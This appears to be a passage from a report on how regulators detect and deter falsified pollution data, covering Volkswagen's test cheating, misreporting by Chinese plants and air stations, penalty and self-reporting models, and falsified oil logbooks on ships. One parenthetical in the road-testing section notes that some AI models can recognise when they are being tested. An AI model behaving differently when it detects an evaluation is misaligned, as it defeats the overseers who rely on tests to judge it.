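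Penalties did not deter Volkswagen either. The $4.3 billion in the 2017 agreement consisted of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Earlier settlements over the cars already on the road came to another $15.7 billion. The total of $20 billion is about $34,000 per car, though not all of it was a fine. If Volkswagen had foreseen this total and put the chance of discovery at only 10 percent, the expected cost would have been $3,400 per car, enough to pay for a good deal of pollution equipment. The company presumably thought discovery was much less likely, or never made the calculation.

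### Testing on the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA changed its tests. In a short letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) announced that EPA might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use, but did not specify those conditions. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press that the changes would include tests on the road.

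This is random inspection applied to the procedure instead of the date. If any ordinary drive might be a test, a car can pass reliably only by keeping its emissions low on every ordinary drive. (People who test AI models face a similar problem, because some models can recognise a test.)

EPA had good reason to keep the standard cycles as well, because road test results are harder to compare between cars. Road tests also have to cover varied conditions. Car B met the limit at a steady speed on flat stretches of motorway, so it might have passed a test that consisted of a single badly chosen trip.

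The European Union began preparing a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using European data that came almost entirely from members of the working group drafting the new test. In its first phase, the test allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Even meeting this looser limit would have been a large improvement. In a later collection of road measurements from diesel cars built to the 80-milligram limit, ICCT found that 10 percent met it and another 16 percent stayed within the road test's allowance. About 13 percent emitted at least ten times the laboratory limit.

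Road tests also spare a regulator some difficult legal arguments. With a limit on road emissions, it only has to measure the exhaust, whatever the engineers intended. Without one, it may have to prove that a carmaker installed a "defeat device", and courts disagree about what that is. In July 2026, the High Court in London largely cleared Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan after examining 20 sample cars. Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* reports that the judge did not think it enough to show that emission controls worked less well outside test conditions. The judge added that most of the claims would have failed under another definition too. The court did find against one system in Mercedes cars and one in some Peugeot-Citroën cars, and scheduled a second trial on damages for October. The EU's highest court has taken a stricter view. According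 to ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars*, some emission strategies that manufacturers themselves have described count as defeat devices under its rulings.

Volkswagen has paid more than 32 billion euros worldwide, but courts are still deciding who was personally responsible. Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported in late November that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, was under way in Braunschweig, where courts still dealt with the affair almost daily. In October 2026, an appeal court in Celle struck down shareholders' approval of a 2021 settlement between Volkswagen and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* puts the damage attributed to Stadler at about 300 million euros, of which he was to pay 4.1 million. A penalty that comes a decade later and falls mostly on the company may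 do little to deter the people who decide whether to cheat.

### Power plants that reported their own emissions

Volkswagen's cars had to run clean during emissions tests because EPA could repeat them in its own laboratory. A power plant keeps its continuous monitor (CEMS) in its own smokestack, so it may be able to change the readings without changing what it emits. From the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to upload hourly CEMS readings to public websites. Its coal power plants had until 1 July 2014 to meet tighter sulphur dioxide limits. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of stack gas in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", the populous and heavily polluted areas around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl river deltas.

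Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the plants' readings against measurements from a NASA satellite instrument. They had data from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. The satellite measures sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so they compared the two only for 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. They estimated how much each measure changed after the deadline, adjusting for the season and, in the satellite data, for weather.

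| | New limit (mg/m³) | Change according to the plants | Change according to the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | No change |
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |

In the other regions, the two sources agree fairly well. The satellite figure should be somewhat smaller because it includes neighbours that did not have to cut their emissions. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, the two declines were almost identical. In the key regions, the plants reported the largest cuts, but the satellite data show no decline.

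The evidence for the key regions is limited to 190 monthly observations, which must come from only about seven plants. The satellite estimate is compatible with a real fall of up to about 17 percent, and the plants' own average is even less precise. There is likely a large gap between the two, but its size is uncertain.

A gap also doesn't prove that anyone falsified data. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that other factories nearby had increased their emissions and masked a real improvement. But a plant may have moved production to boilers without a monitor, so every reading could be correct and the total still misleading. They also looked at periods, averaging 19 days, in which a plant sent no data and reported that its pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after such a period than before it, while elsewhere little changed.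 The plants may have adjusted their monitors during that time, or they may have repaired their pollution controls.

Karplus and colleagues call the mismatch "suggestive of misreporting", which seems fair. But many plants clearly reported honestly, or at least did not hide every violation. After the deadline, readings in the key regions met the limit only about half the time, and nearly half the plants there still had not complied in June 2016.

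### City air stations

Chinese officials also had reasons to report clean air, because the central government judged local leaders partly on air quality and their promotion could depend on it. Nobody validated the data that local environmental bureaus collected and passed on, so the bureaus could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing started posting hourly readings that were typically worse than the official ones.

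In 2012, the central government began connecting stations to a national network that sent their readings to it and to the public in real time. The system raises an alert when neighbouring stations report conflicting readings. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so better instruments could not explain any jump in reported PM10 when a station joined the network.

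*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch. Seven to twelve months later, readings were still higher than before the switch.

Many cities switched on 1 January, when winter pollution is high, so the researchers adjusted for season and weather. Other cities chose their own date, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the cities that switched on the deadline and found an even larger jump of 57 micrograms. Neither satellite data nor the monitors at US consulates showed a jump in particles at the time of the switch. The new network also required more hours of data for each daily average, but this could not account for the increase.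 Together, these checks are strong evidence that officials had been underreporting pollution, stronger than the evidence against the power plants.

The jump in reported PM10 varied widely between cities. Among the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant increase, and in 12 the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to have larger jumps. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Officials gained little by understating these pollutants, because PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time.

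The false readings had misled residents as well as the government. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. Cities also publicised air pollution more at the time, so better data may not be the only reason searches rose.

### What a missing reading costs

A firm that can't falsify its readings may still be able to stop them. Mu and colleagues found that some US agencies shut down air monitors on days with bad air, which benefits the agencies because EPA leaves missing days out of its averages. But power plants in the US Acid Rain Program, which must hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, must fill in a value for every hour in which they burn fuel without a valid reading.

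The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the official online edition of federal regulations, sets out how plants must fill gaps in their emissions data. The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the plant's data availability, which is the share of its operating hours with valid data. A plant with at least 95 percent availability can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hour before and the hour after. Between 90 and 95 percent, it can do this only for gaps of up to eight hours. For longer gaps or lower availability, it generally has to use a high value from its last 720 hours of valid data. Below 80 percent, it must assume the highest concentration it could emit.

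Suppose a coal plant normally emits 2 tons an hour and could emit 8 with the dirtiest coal. In its last 720 hours of data, the 90th percentile (the level that one reading in ten exceeded) was 2.4 tons an hour, the 95th percentile was 2.6 and the maximum was 3. The plant's monitor then fails for 48 hours, during which the plant actually emits 96 tons. The rule applies to concentrations, but tons are proportional to concentration if the gas flow is steady.

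| Data availability | Value for each missing hour | Tons recorded in 48 hours | Extra permits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 2.4 (90th percentile) | 115 | 19 |
| 90–95% | 2.6 (95th percentile) | 125 | 29 |
| 80–90% | 3 (recent maximum) | 144 | 48 |
| Below 80% | 8 (highest possible) | 384 | 288 |

If a permit costs $500, the gap costs a plant with reliable data $9,600 and one with very patchy data $144,000. This gives honest operators a reason to repair their monitors quickly and keep spares.

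The rule is less effective against a plant that switches off its monitor to hide something. Suppose the plant burns cheaper coal during the 48 hours and emits 5 tons an hour, or 240 tons in total. With availability above 95 percent, it would need permits for only 115 tons, leaving 125 tons uncovered. It would need permits for 384 tons, more than it emitted, if availability were below 80 percent. In this example, hiding stays profitable until the plant has lost a fifth of its data, or 73 days' worth if it runs all year.

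EPA could require the highest possible value from the first missing hour, but then an honest plant would pay $144,000 for a two-day breakdown. The rules for plants with sulphur dioxide scrubbers are a better compromise. Such a plant may use lower values if it can show that the scrubber was working properly during the gap, which an honest plant can usually do easily.

### Keeping continuous monitors honest

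Real-time data reduced false readings at the city air stations, but automatic hourly uploads did not prevent them at the Chinese power plants. The most plausible reason is that the central government could control the stations' measurements and data transmission remotely, while the plants kept charge of their own monitors. In Surat, too, devices that plants had calibrated themselves read too low. The two studies of China cover different pollutants and institutions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that regulators should pay at least as much attention to who can adjust an instrument as to how often it takes a reading.

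Even when a regulator holds the instrument, other people can change the air that reaches it. Chinese media have reported on people spraying water in front of air monitors, which lowers the readings without anyone touching the device or the data. To detect this, a regulator needs a second source of data that the firm can't influence. Portable instruments provided one for Volkswagen's cars, and satellites and consulate monitors did in China.

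The second source of data can be fairly crude, like the screening tool that EPA promised for its air monitors, but it has to distinguish one firm from its neighbours. Only 16 percent of the power plants that Karplus and colleagues studied were isolated enough for their satellite comparison. For the rest, a regulator would have to send someone to the smokestack with a second instrument, at a time the plant could not predict.

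Finally, the penalty for a false or missing reading must be higher than the penalty for an accurate reading above the limit. In China, the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Suppose a plant would be fined 100,000 yuan for exceeding the limit and 50,000 for falsifying data, and would pay only the smaller fine if caught falsifying. It would save money by falsifying its data even if inspectors caught it every time.

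## Self-reporting and penalty design in US pollution law

A firm has a reason to report its own violation if it expects to lose less by reporting it than by hiding it. US pollution law relies heavily on such reports because plants know much more about their emissions than inspectors do. Plants must report some violations, and EPA offers lower penalties to firms that report others voluntarily.

### When a violator will report itself

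Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's model of deterrence. Suppose the fine is $100,000 and the regulator detects 20 percent of violations. A violator who stays silent expects to pay $20,000. If the regulator charges $19,900 to anyone who confesses, confessing saves the violator $100 on average.

Let p be the chance of detection, f the fine and s the charge for a self-reported violation. A violator reports if s is no higher than the expected fine, pf, so a firm breaks the rule if its gain from doing so exceeds the lower of s and pf. Setting s just below pf therefore barely changes which firms violate. Suppose pf is $20,000 and s is $19,900. A firm that would gain $15,000 complies with or without the option to self-report. A firm that would gain $30,000 violates either way, but with the option it also reports.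 Only firms that would gain between $19,900 and $20,000 switch from complying to violating.

Deterrence is thus almost unchanged, but enforcement becomes cheaper. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms violate and an inspection costs $2,000. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 200 firms for $400,000 and catches about 20 violators. With self-reporting, all 100 violators report themselves, and the regulator inspects 20 percent of the other 900 firms for $360,000. It collects about $2 million in fines either way, but with self-reporting it learns of every violation and can have the damage cleaned up sooner. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a certain $19,900 instead of facing a 20 percent chance of a $100,000 fine.

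A firm might still confess to a small violation to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to keep inspecting firms that report minor violations, though less often than firms that report none. If the highest charge is S, the chance of inspecting a firm that has paid a lower charge s should be

(S − s) / (f − s).

Suppose the maximum fine is $100,000, and a firm is charged $20,000 for reporting a large spill and $5,000 for reporting a small one. A firm that reports a large spill as small pays $5,000, plus another $95,000 if caught. If the chance of being caught is about 16 percent, its expected cost is $20,000, the same as for an honest report, so it gains nothing by lying.

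Self-reporting depends on the chance of detection. If that chance falls from 20 to 1 percent, the charge for confessing has to fall to just under $1,000. When the chance is zero, as on the 27 safe days between monthly visits in the worked example, no violator will pay anything to confess. The regulator could offer an amnesty, but that would not deter anyone. Self-reporting therefore can't replace unpredictable inspections or some other way of finding hidden violations.

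Even when the average chance of detection is high, some firms may know that their own chance is low. A firm whose remote plant has a 5 percent chance of detection won't report a violation if the charge for doing so is based on an average of 20 percent. The violators who come forward will then tend to be those the regulator was most likely to catch anyway. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that some firms stay silent because they underestimate the risk or don't know they have broken a rule, and that the discounts regulators offer are often too small.

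### Discharge reports under the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act requires a factory or sewage plant that releases wastewater into a US river to have a permit, which usually limits the amount or concentration of each pollutant. The plant samples its own wastewater and, typically every month, sends the regulator a discharge monitoring report that lists the results next to the limits. The public can see these reports, and citizens can sue a plant over violations it has reported.

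Failing to report is itself a violation, so a plant over its limit has to choose between an honest report and a false one. The calculation is the same as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If an honest report of a violation costs the plant $20,000 and a false one has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $400,000 to deter it.

Most violations of the Act's permit limits lead to civil penalties at worst, but a manager who knowingly signs a false report commits a crime. This gives the manager a strong reason to tell the truth, even if the company would profit from a lie. The maximum penalties for lying are still lower than those for knowingly violating a permit. A first conviction for knowingly making a false statement carries up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, compared with up to three years and $50,000 a day for a knowing permit violation.

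A plant can also mislead the regulator without falsifying a number. If its permit requires one sample a week, it may be able to choose a day when the treatment equipment is working well. Federal rules require samples to be representative, and a plant that takes extra samples with approved methods must report those too. The reporting rule stops a plant from taking ten samples and reporting only the cleanest, but it doesn't stop the plant from taking its only sample on a good day. EPA also sends test samples to the laboratories that many large plants use, to see whether they measure correctly. These tests are a kind of backcheck on the laboratory, but they can't show what the plant released on days when it took no sample.

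Nobody knows how many discharge reports are false. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, studied a different set of reports, which US plants submit yearly on their toxic emissions. They found that large reductions in reported air emissions did not always match EPA's monitor readings. Reports of lead and nitric acid also had unusual digit patterns, which can be a sign of invented or carelessly estimated numbers.

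Criminal cases show that some firms lie for years. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) describes an Oregon wood-treatment company that routinely boiled off hazardous wastewater while its president lied to state regulators. In April 2025, a court fined the companies involved $1.5 million and sentenced the president to 90 days in prison. Hino Motors, a truck maker, falsified emissions data from 2010 to 2019 and imported more than 105,000 engines that broke US rules. These cases don't show how common false reports are, because prosecutors can only charge the ones they discover, sometimes with insiders' help.

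Discharge reports remain compulsory, and EPA has recently put more emphasis on helping plants comply. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it gave free technical help to 59 wastewater systems and held six webinars for small treatment plants, with an average audience of 650. Its annual results don't include the number of late, missing or false discharge reports.

### EPA's audit policy

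EPA also reduces penalties for firms that report violations it might not otherwise have found. Its civil penalties generally combine a "gravity" part, based on the severity of the violation, with a part that recovers the money the firm saved by not complying. Under the audit policy, EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm meets nine conditions. It waives 75 percent if the firm meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme. EPA will also not recommend criminal prosecution if the firm meets the relevant conditions.

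The firm has to disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it and usually has to correct it within 60. The 21 days start when any employee has good reason to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't wait to see whether an inspector notices. The firm must also disclose the violation before EPA or another regulator would probably have found it. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and repeats of the same violation at a site within three years.

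Violations that a plant discovers through legally required monitoring don't qualify either. For example, a plant that finds too much ammonia in its monthly wastewater sample gets no discount, which makes sense because it already had to report the result.

Whether a firm gains from disclosing a violation depends on how much it saved by breaking the rule. Suppose the full penalty would be $100,000, including $20,000 that the firm saved, and the chance of detection is 20 percent. With the full discount, the firm pays $20,000 if it discloses, the same amount it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. With the 75 percent discount, it pays $40,000, so it is better off disclosing only if the chance of detection exceeds 40 percent. If the firm saved nothing, for example because it forgot to file a form, the full discount reduces the penalty to zero, and disclosure makes sense even when detection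 is unlikely.

The policy should therefore attract more paperwork violations than profitable ones, and it seems to. *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports about 545 disclosures a year through EPA's online system. More than half concerned emergency-planning law, which requires facilities to tell emergency services and the public about hazardous chemicals. Such violations can be serious in a fire, but they are very different from secretly switching off a filter to save money. The online system was also designed to handle routine cases quickly, which may have increased their share of disclosures.

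EPA's discount for self-reporting is often much larger than the one in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where the violator still pays nearly the full expected fine. A firm that expects to pay nothing after confessing might break a rule deliberately and then disclose the violation. EPA reduces this risk by excluding repeat violations and keeping the right to recover whatever the firm saved by violating. But recovering the savings also discourages firms from disclosing the most profitable violations. EPA can't make the policy more generous to these violators without giving firms more reason to violate.

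### Do firms that disclose improve?

A firm might also disclose a minor violation to make inspectors think it is trustworthy. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators did turn their attention away from firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. On average, these firms later complied better and improved their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified.

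An earlier version of the study is less encouraging about facilities with bad records. In it, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for those with good compliance records, but they found no such improvement among those with more problematic histories.

Firms choose whether to disclose, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the policy caused. A company that has just hired a careful environmental manager may disclose old violations and pollute less because of that hire. But a regulator deciding where to send inspectors mainly needs to know whether disclosure predicts good behaviour. It seems to for firms with clean records, which probably need fewer inspections anyway. A regulator should be more cautious about rewarding a habitual violator with fewer inspections,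 especially if the firm has disclosed only a minor violation.

### Disclosure and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The audit policy was still in force on these terms in mid-2026. The number of disclosures has changed little in ten years, but the number of facilities they cover varies a lot because one company can disclose violations at many sites. EPA's disclosure figures include agreements with new owners of facilities, who get more generous terms.

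| Fiscal year | EPA inspections on site | Disclosures | Facilities covered | Civil court cases concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,462 | 542 | 931 | 104 |
| 2019 | 8,173 | 635 | 1,901 | 102 |
| 2021 | 3,305 | 665 | 755 | 115 |
| 2024 | 8,611 | 527 | 540 | 60 |
| 2025 | 8,296 | 538 | 957 | 49 |

Disclosures reached a ten-year high in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, although EPA made about 60 percent fewer visits that year than in 2019. This suggests that disclosures don't depend closely on the current risk of an EPA inspection. But EPA did much more off-site monitoring in 2021, and state agencies also carry out inspections, so the risk of detection may have fallen less than the number of visits did. Firms may also disclose for reasons other than fear of an inspection, such as resolving violations before a sale.

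EPA and environmental groups disagree about whether the agency's enforcement is getting weaker. In March 2026, EPA announced that it had concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and credited its "compliance first" approach. Bogardus (2026) reported for E&E News that former officials thought the Biden administration deserved the credit, and that environmental groups had found a historic downturn in enforcement under President Trump. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so it covers parts of both administrations.

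The totals also don't show that the mix of cases has changed. EPA concluded 49 civil cases in court, less than half as many as in 2016. EDGI, a group that tracks environmental data, objects in its commentary *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release* that EPA now relies almost entirely on administrative cases, even against the worst polluters. Statutes generally cap the penalties EPA can impose without going to court. EPA assessed $652 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, but 69 percent of that came from Hino Motors.

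D'Angelo and Green (2025) advised companies in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* that the administration seemed to prefer cooperation and voluntary disclosure to adversarial enforcement. Cooperation can work well with firms that want to comply. But if firms come to expect small penalties, the discount for disclosure becomes less valuable, and EPA may eventually receive fewer disclosures. The figures for fiscal 2025 don't show this decline.

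### Why the largest fine isn't always the best

In the basic models of Becker and of Kaplow and Shavell, the regulator should set the fine as high as possible and save money on inspections. In practice, a regulator can't collect more than the violator owns, which is little for a firm close to bankruptcy. If a firm worth $500,000 has a 2 percent chance of getting caught, its expected fine can't exceed $10,000, whatever the statute allows.

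The threat of prison can help where fines alone can't deter violations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if only those who hide a violation face prison, the threat can persuade violators to report themselves and pay a fine, so the state rarely has to imprison anyone. This works best when the regulator can identify a responsible person, such as the manager who signs a discharge report.

Officials may also hesitate to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion. In Gujarat, for example, the regulator rarely closed plants only slightly over a pollution limit. A ruinous fine also makes mistakes much worse, because a faulty inspection may lead the regulator to fine an innocent firm even if every guilty one confesses.

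Setting the same fine for every violation also gives a firm no reason to stop at a small one. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser violation marginal deterrence, a term that Kaplow and Shavell trace to George Stigler. Suppose a plant saves $1,000 for each ton of waste it dumps, the chance of detection is 20 percent, and the fine is $100,000 for any amount. The expected fine is $20,000, so the plant profits from dumping 30 tons and profits more from dumping 100. A fine of $6,000 a ton would cost the plant an expected $1,200 for each ton, more than it saves. The fines in Surat's emissions market were similar to this per-ton fine.

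### Harrington's puzzle

By the 1980s, US pollution enforcement seemed to contradict the economic theory of deterrence. Regulators rarely fined the violators they found, and the fines were small, but most firms apparently complied most of the time. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, suggested that firms may comply because a violation today affects how the regulator will treat them in future.

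In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict one. If it catches a firm in the lenient group violating the rules, it moves that firm to the strict group, where penalties are higher and inspections may be more frequent. The firm can return to the lenient group only if an inspector later finds it in compliance.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $10,000 a month, the law caps the fine at $24,000, and the regulator inspects at random in one month out of four. If the regulator treats all firms alike, the expected fine is $6,000 a month, so the firm always violates. Now suppose the regulator only warns violators in the lenient group and imposes the full fine on those in the strict group, without inspecting either group more often. A firm that always violates ends up in the strict group permanently and still pays an average of $6,000 a month.

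But the firm can cut its average cost to $5,000 a month by complying whenever it is in the strict group. It then spends an average of four months there, at $10,000 a month, before an inspection returns it to the lenient group. There it violates for another four months on average before an inspector catches it. If the firm is patient enough to care about these later savings, compliance rises from zero to half of all months, even though the regulator makes no extra visits and never collects a fine.

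Harrington's model explains how firms can comply even when they almost never pay fines, but very weak penalties would still be ineffective. In this example, the firm would spend at most $6,000 a month on average to avoid an expected fine of that size, so the regulator could achieve at most 60 percent compliance. To reach 90 percent, it would need an expected fine of at least $9,000 a month in the strict group, for example by inspecting there in three months out of eight.

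The inspections in the strict group also need to be unpredictable. Otherwise, a firm could comply only for the visit, return to the lenient group and start violating again. Such behaviour may explain part of the original puzzle, because the evidence that firms complied came largely from their own reports and from inspections they could prepare for.

EPA enforces air-pollution law in a similar way. It can label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator", and the plant then faces closer scrutiny and higher fines until it resolves the violations. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of this escalation. They modelled how plants decide when to invest in pollution control, given that a violation now affects how EPA treats them later. They inferred from plants' actual decisions how burdensome the plants found investment,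 fines and high-priority status.

They then simulated a system that ignored a plant's history but collected the same total in fines. Pollution damage was 164 percent higher than under the existing system. This suggests that the same total in fines prevents much more damage when it is concentrated on repeat offenders than when it is spread over all violators. However, nobody has tested this by abolishing escalation, and the estimate depends on how far ahead plants plan. It is also less relevant to violations that regulators never find, since these don't add to a plant's record.

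### Regular inspections for firms that report

Both Kaplow and Shavell's scheme and Harrington's assume that the regulator keeps inspecting as promised. This is a particular problem when firms report honestly, because an inspection then tells the regulator nothing new. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, studied how a regulator that can't bind itself in advance can still be believed. (An earlier draft is by Wagner and Knoepfle (2021); Achim formerly published as Wagner.)

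In the model, a firm is either in compliance or not, and its status can change only when a chance event occurs, such as an equipment failure. Effort makes the firm more likely to be in compliance after such an event but doesn't guarantee it. The firm always knows its own status and reports it to the regulator, who can verify the report only through a costly inspection.

In the best arrangement for the regulator, it inspects at regular intervals, on dates the firm knows, as long as the firm reports compliance. If the firm reports a breach, inspections stop and the firm pays a fine at once, then makes steady, smaller payments until it is back in compliance. The initial fine starts near zero just after an inspection and rises as the next one approaches, so a firm that delays reporting in the hope of fixing the problem before the inspector comes risks a larger fine. EPA's 21-day deadline is also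 meant to discourage delay.

The inspection dates are predictable so that the firm can check on the regulator. If the regulator misses a known date, the firm notices at once, concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort. This gives the regulator a good reason to turn up, even though it already knows what it will find. With random dates, the firm couldn't tell a skipped inspection from a month with none scheduled, so the regulator would be tempted to skip. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that this could help explain why US aviation rules require aircraft checks at regular intervals. Varas and colleagues had attributed the regular intervals to the value of the information.

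Regular inspections are best in this model only because the regulator can't commit itself. If it could, random inspections would be cheaper, as in most of the models discussed earlier. The difference can be very large. The table applies Achim and Knoepfle's formulas to a firm that spends $100,000 a year on compliance and can lose at most $3 million. It assumes an interest rate of 10 percent and a 90 percent probability that a firm making full effort is in compliance after a chance event.

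| Average time between chance events | Gap between regular inspections | Average gap between random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 28 months | 14.5 years |
| One month | 17 weeks | 17 years |
| One week | 30 days | 17 years |

The random inspections can be so rare because the firm would lose up to $3 million if one of them exposed a lie. The regular ones have to be more frequent, especially when a firm's state changes quickly. A firm that hides a breach has more hope of being back in compliance when the inspector arrives if breaches usually last for days rather than months. The cost of regular inspections grows without limit as the state becomes less persistent.

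The model therefore supports regular inspections of things a firm can't easily replace overnight, such as worn-out safety equipment. But if a factory can switch on its filter the evening before a visit, the regulator would do better to find a way to commit itself to random inspections.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to do this. One is to separate the decision to inspect from the cost of inspecting. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national supervisor schedules audits, but the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that sets the dates saves nothing by skipping one. The other, which Varas and colleagues also mention, is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms. If the regulator publishes the results, everyone can see whether it has kept its promise. EPA already publishes inspection records in an online database that listed more than 44,000 inspected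 facilities for the year to April 2021.

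## Oil dumped at sea: falsified logbooks and rewards for crew who report it

Self-reporting depends on some risk that the regulator will discover what a firm hides, and on the open sea that risk is close to zero. Authorities inspect ships only in port, and a ship can be at sea for weeks. If the crew pumps oily waste overboard during the voyage, the oil is far behind the ship by the time an inspector boards.

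Most of this waste is bilge water, an oily mixture that collects at the bottom of a ship's engine rooms. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) lets a ship discharge it only after removing nearly all the oil. *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) gives the limit as 15 parts per million, or about a tablespoon of oil in a cubic metre of water. To meet this limit, ships carry an oily water separator and a monitor that stops the discharge if too much oil remains. The crew must also log in an oil record book how they treat and discharge the waste.

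Ships can leave the waste at a port instead. This can be very expensive, while dumping it costs the company nothing at the time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Investigates Possible "Magic Pipe" Case on MSC Poesia*.

### Why a clean ship with a false logbook passes

Crews that dump bilge water usually pump it around the separator, often through a temporary connection known as a "magic pipe". They can remove the pipe before the ship reaches port and leave the discharge out of the record book. The inspector then finds a working separator, ordinary piping and an orderly record book, and cannot tell from the ship itself what it released at sea. Surprise inspections help little, because the crew knows that inspectors can board only in port and has the whole voyage to prepare.

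The oil monitor has the same weakness as the smokestack monitors at Chinese power plants, because the people it is meant to check also run it. Some engineers have fed it clean water while oily water went overboard. Radar satellites can detect oil slicks on the open sea, but only when they pass over, and someone still has to identify the ship that left the slick.

### Punishing the record instead of the discharge

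US prosecutors generally have no jurisdiction over a foreign ship's discharge in international waters, which is a matter for the country whose flag the ship flies. According to The Maritime Executive, other countries rarely treat such discharges as crimes.

Prosecutors in the United States therefore bring charges over the false record. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS), which puts MARPOL into US law, makes it a crime for a ship to enter a US port without an accurate oil record book, wherever the oil went into the sea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator and Owner of Oil Tanker Plead Guilty and Are Sentenced* describes a typical case, in which the charges arose from two US port calls where the crew of the tanker Kriti Ruby presented false records. Baird Maritime's *Two Greek shipping companies plead guilty to pollution-related charges in US* reports that the companies were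 fined $3.375 million, plus $1.125 million for community service. The court also sentenced the ship's chief engineer and second engineer.

Prosecuting a ship's false records rather than the dumping itself gives investigators much longer to find evidence. Oil at sea soon disperses, but MARPOL requires a ship to keep its record book for three years after the last entry, and the crew must show it to any inspector who asks. If a ship has dumped oil and then calls at a US port, its crew must show the inspector either a false record or one that records the dumping.

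To an inspector, a carefully falsified logbook looks much like an accurate one, so the law relies on the crew to report the fraud. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018), a court may pay up to half of the fine to a person whose information leads to a conviction.

Rewards can be powerful because it is hard to dump waste without other people in the engine room noticing. Suppose ten crew members know about it and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 40 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 65 percent, and the expected fine, if the penalty is $2 million, rises from $0.8 million to $1.3 million. This assumes that every report leads to a conviction and that crew members decide independently. In practice, their decisions are probably linked, because a chief engineer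 who frightens one crew member is likely to frighten the others too.

### The Caribbean Princess

The largest case began in August 2013 with a newly hired engineer on the Caribbean Princess, a cruise ship operated by Princess Cruise Lines, part of Carnival Corporation. The US Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* reports that the ship released about 4,200 gallons (16,000 litres) of oily waste about 23 miles off the English coast, while engineers ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment to create a digital record of a legal discharge. Seitz (2022), the judge in the case, writes that the new engineer first complained to supervisors, who condoned the practice. He took photographs, resigned and reported the ship to the British maritime authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard.

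Inspectors boarded the ship in England and again in New York, about three weeks after the discharge. They knew what to look for, but senior engineers had dismantled the pipe once they suspected that someone had informed the authorities, and crew members lied during both inspections on the engineers' orders. The chief engineer also staged a sham inquiry in the control room, where a device recorded conversations, while holding up a sign that read "LA is listening", a reference to the company's headquarters in Los Angeles. Without the photographs, the inspectors might well have found nothing.

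Investigators found that the ship had been dumping waste since 2005, a year after it entered service, and that four other Princess ships had used illegal practices too. None of the discharges appeared in the record books. The chief engineer had told subordinates that leaving the waste in port cost too much.

Carnival had already pleaded guilty in 2002 to falsifying records to hide pollution from six ships, according to the Court Appointed Monitor (2018), who oversaw the company. The court ordered an environmental compliance plan, which still covered the Caribbean Princess when its crew started dumping.

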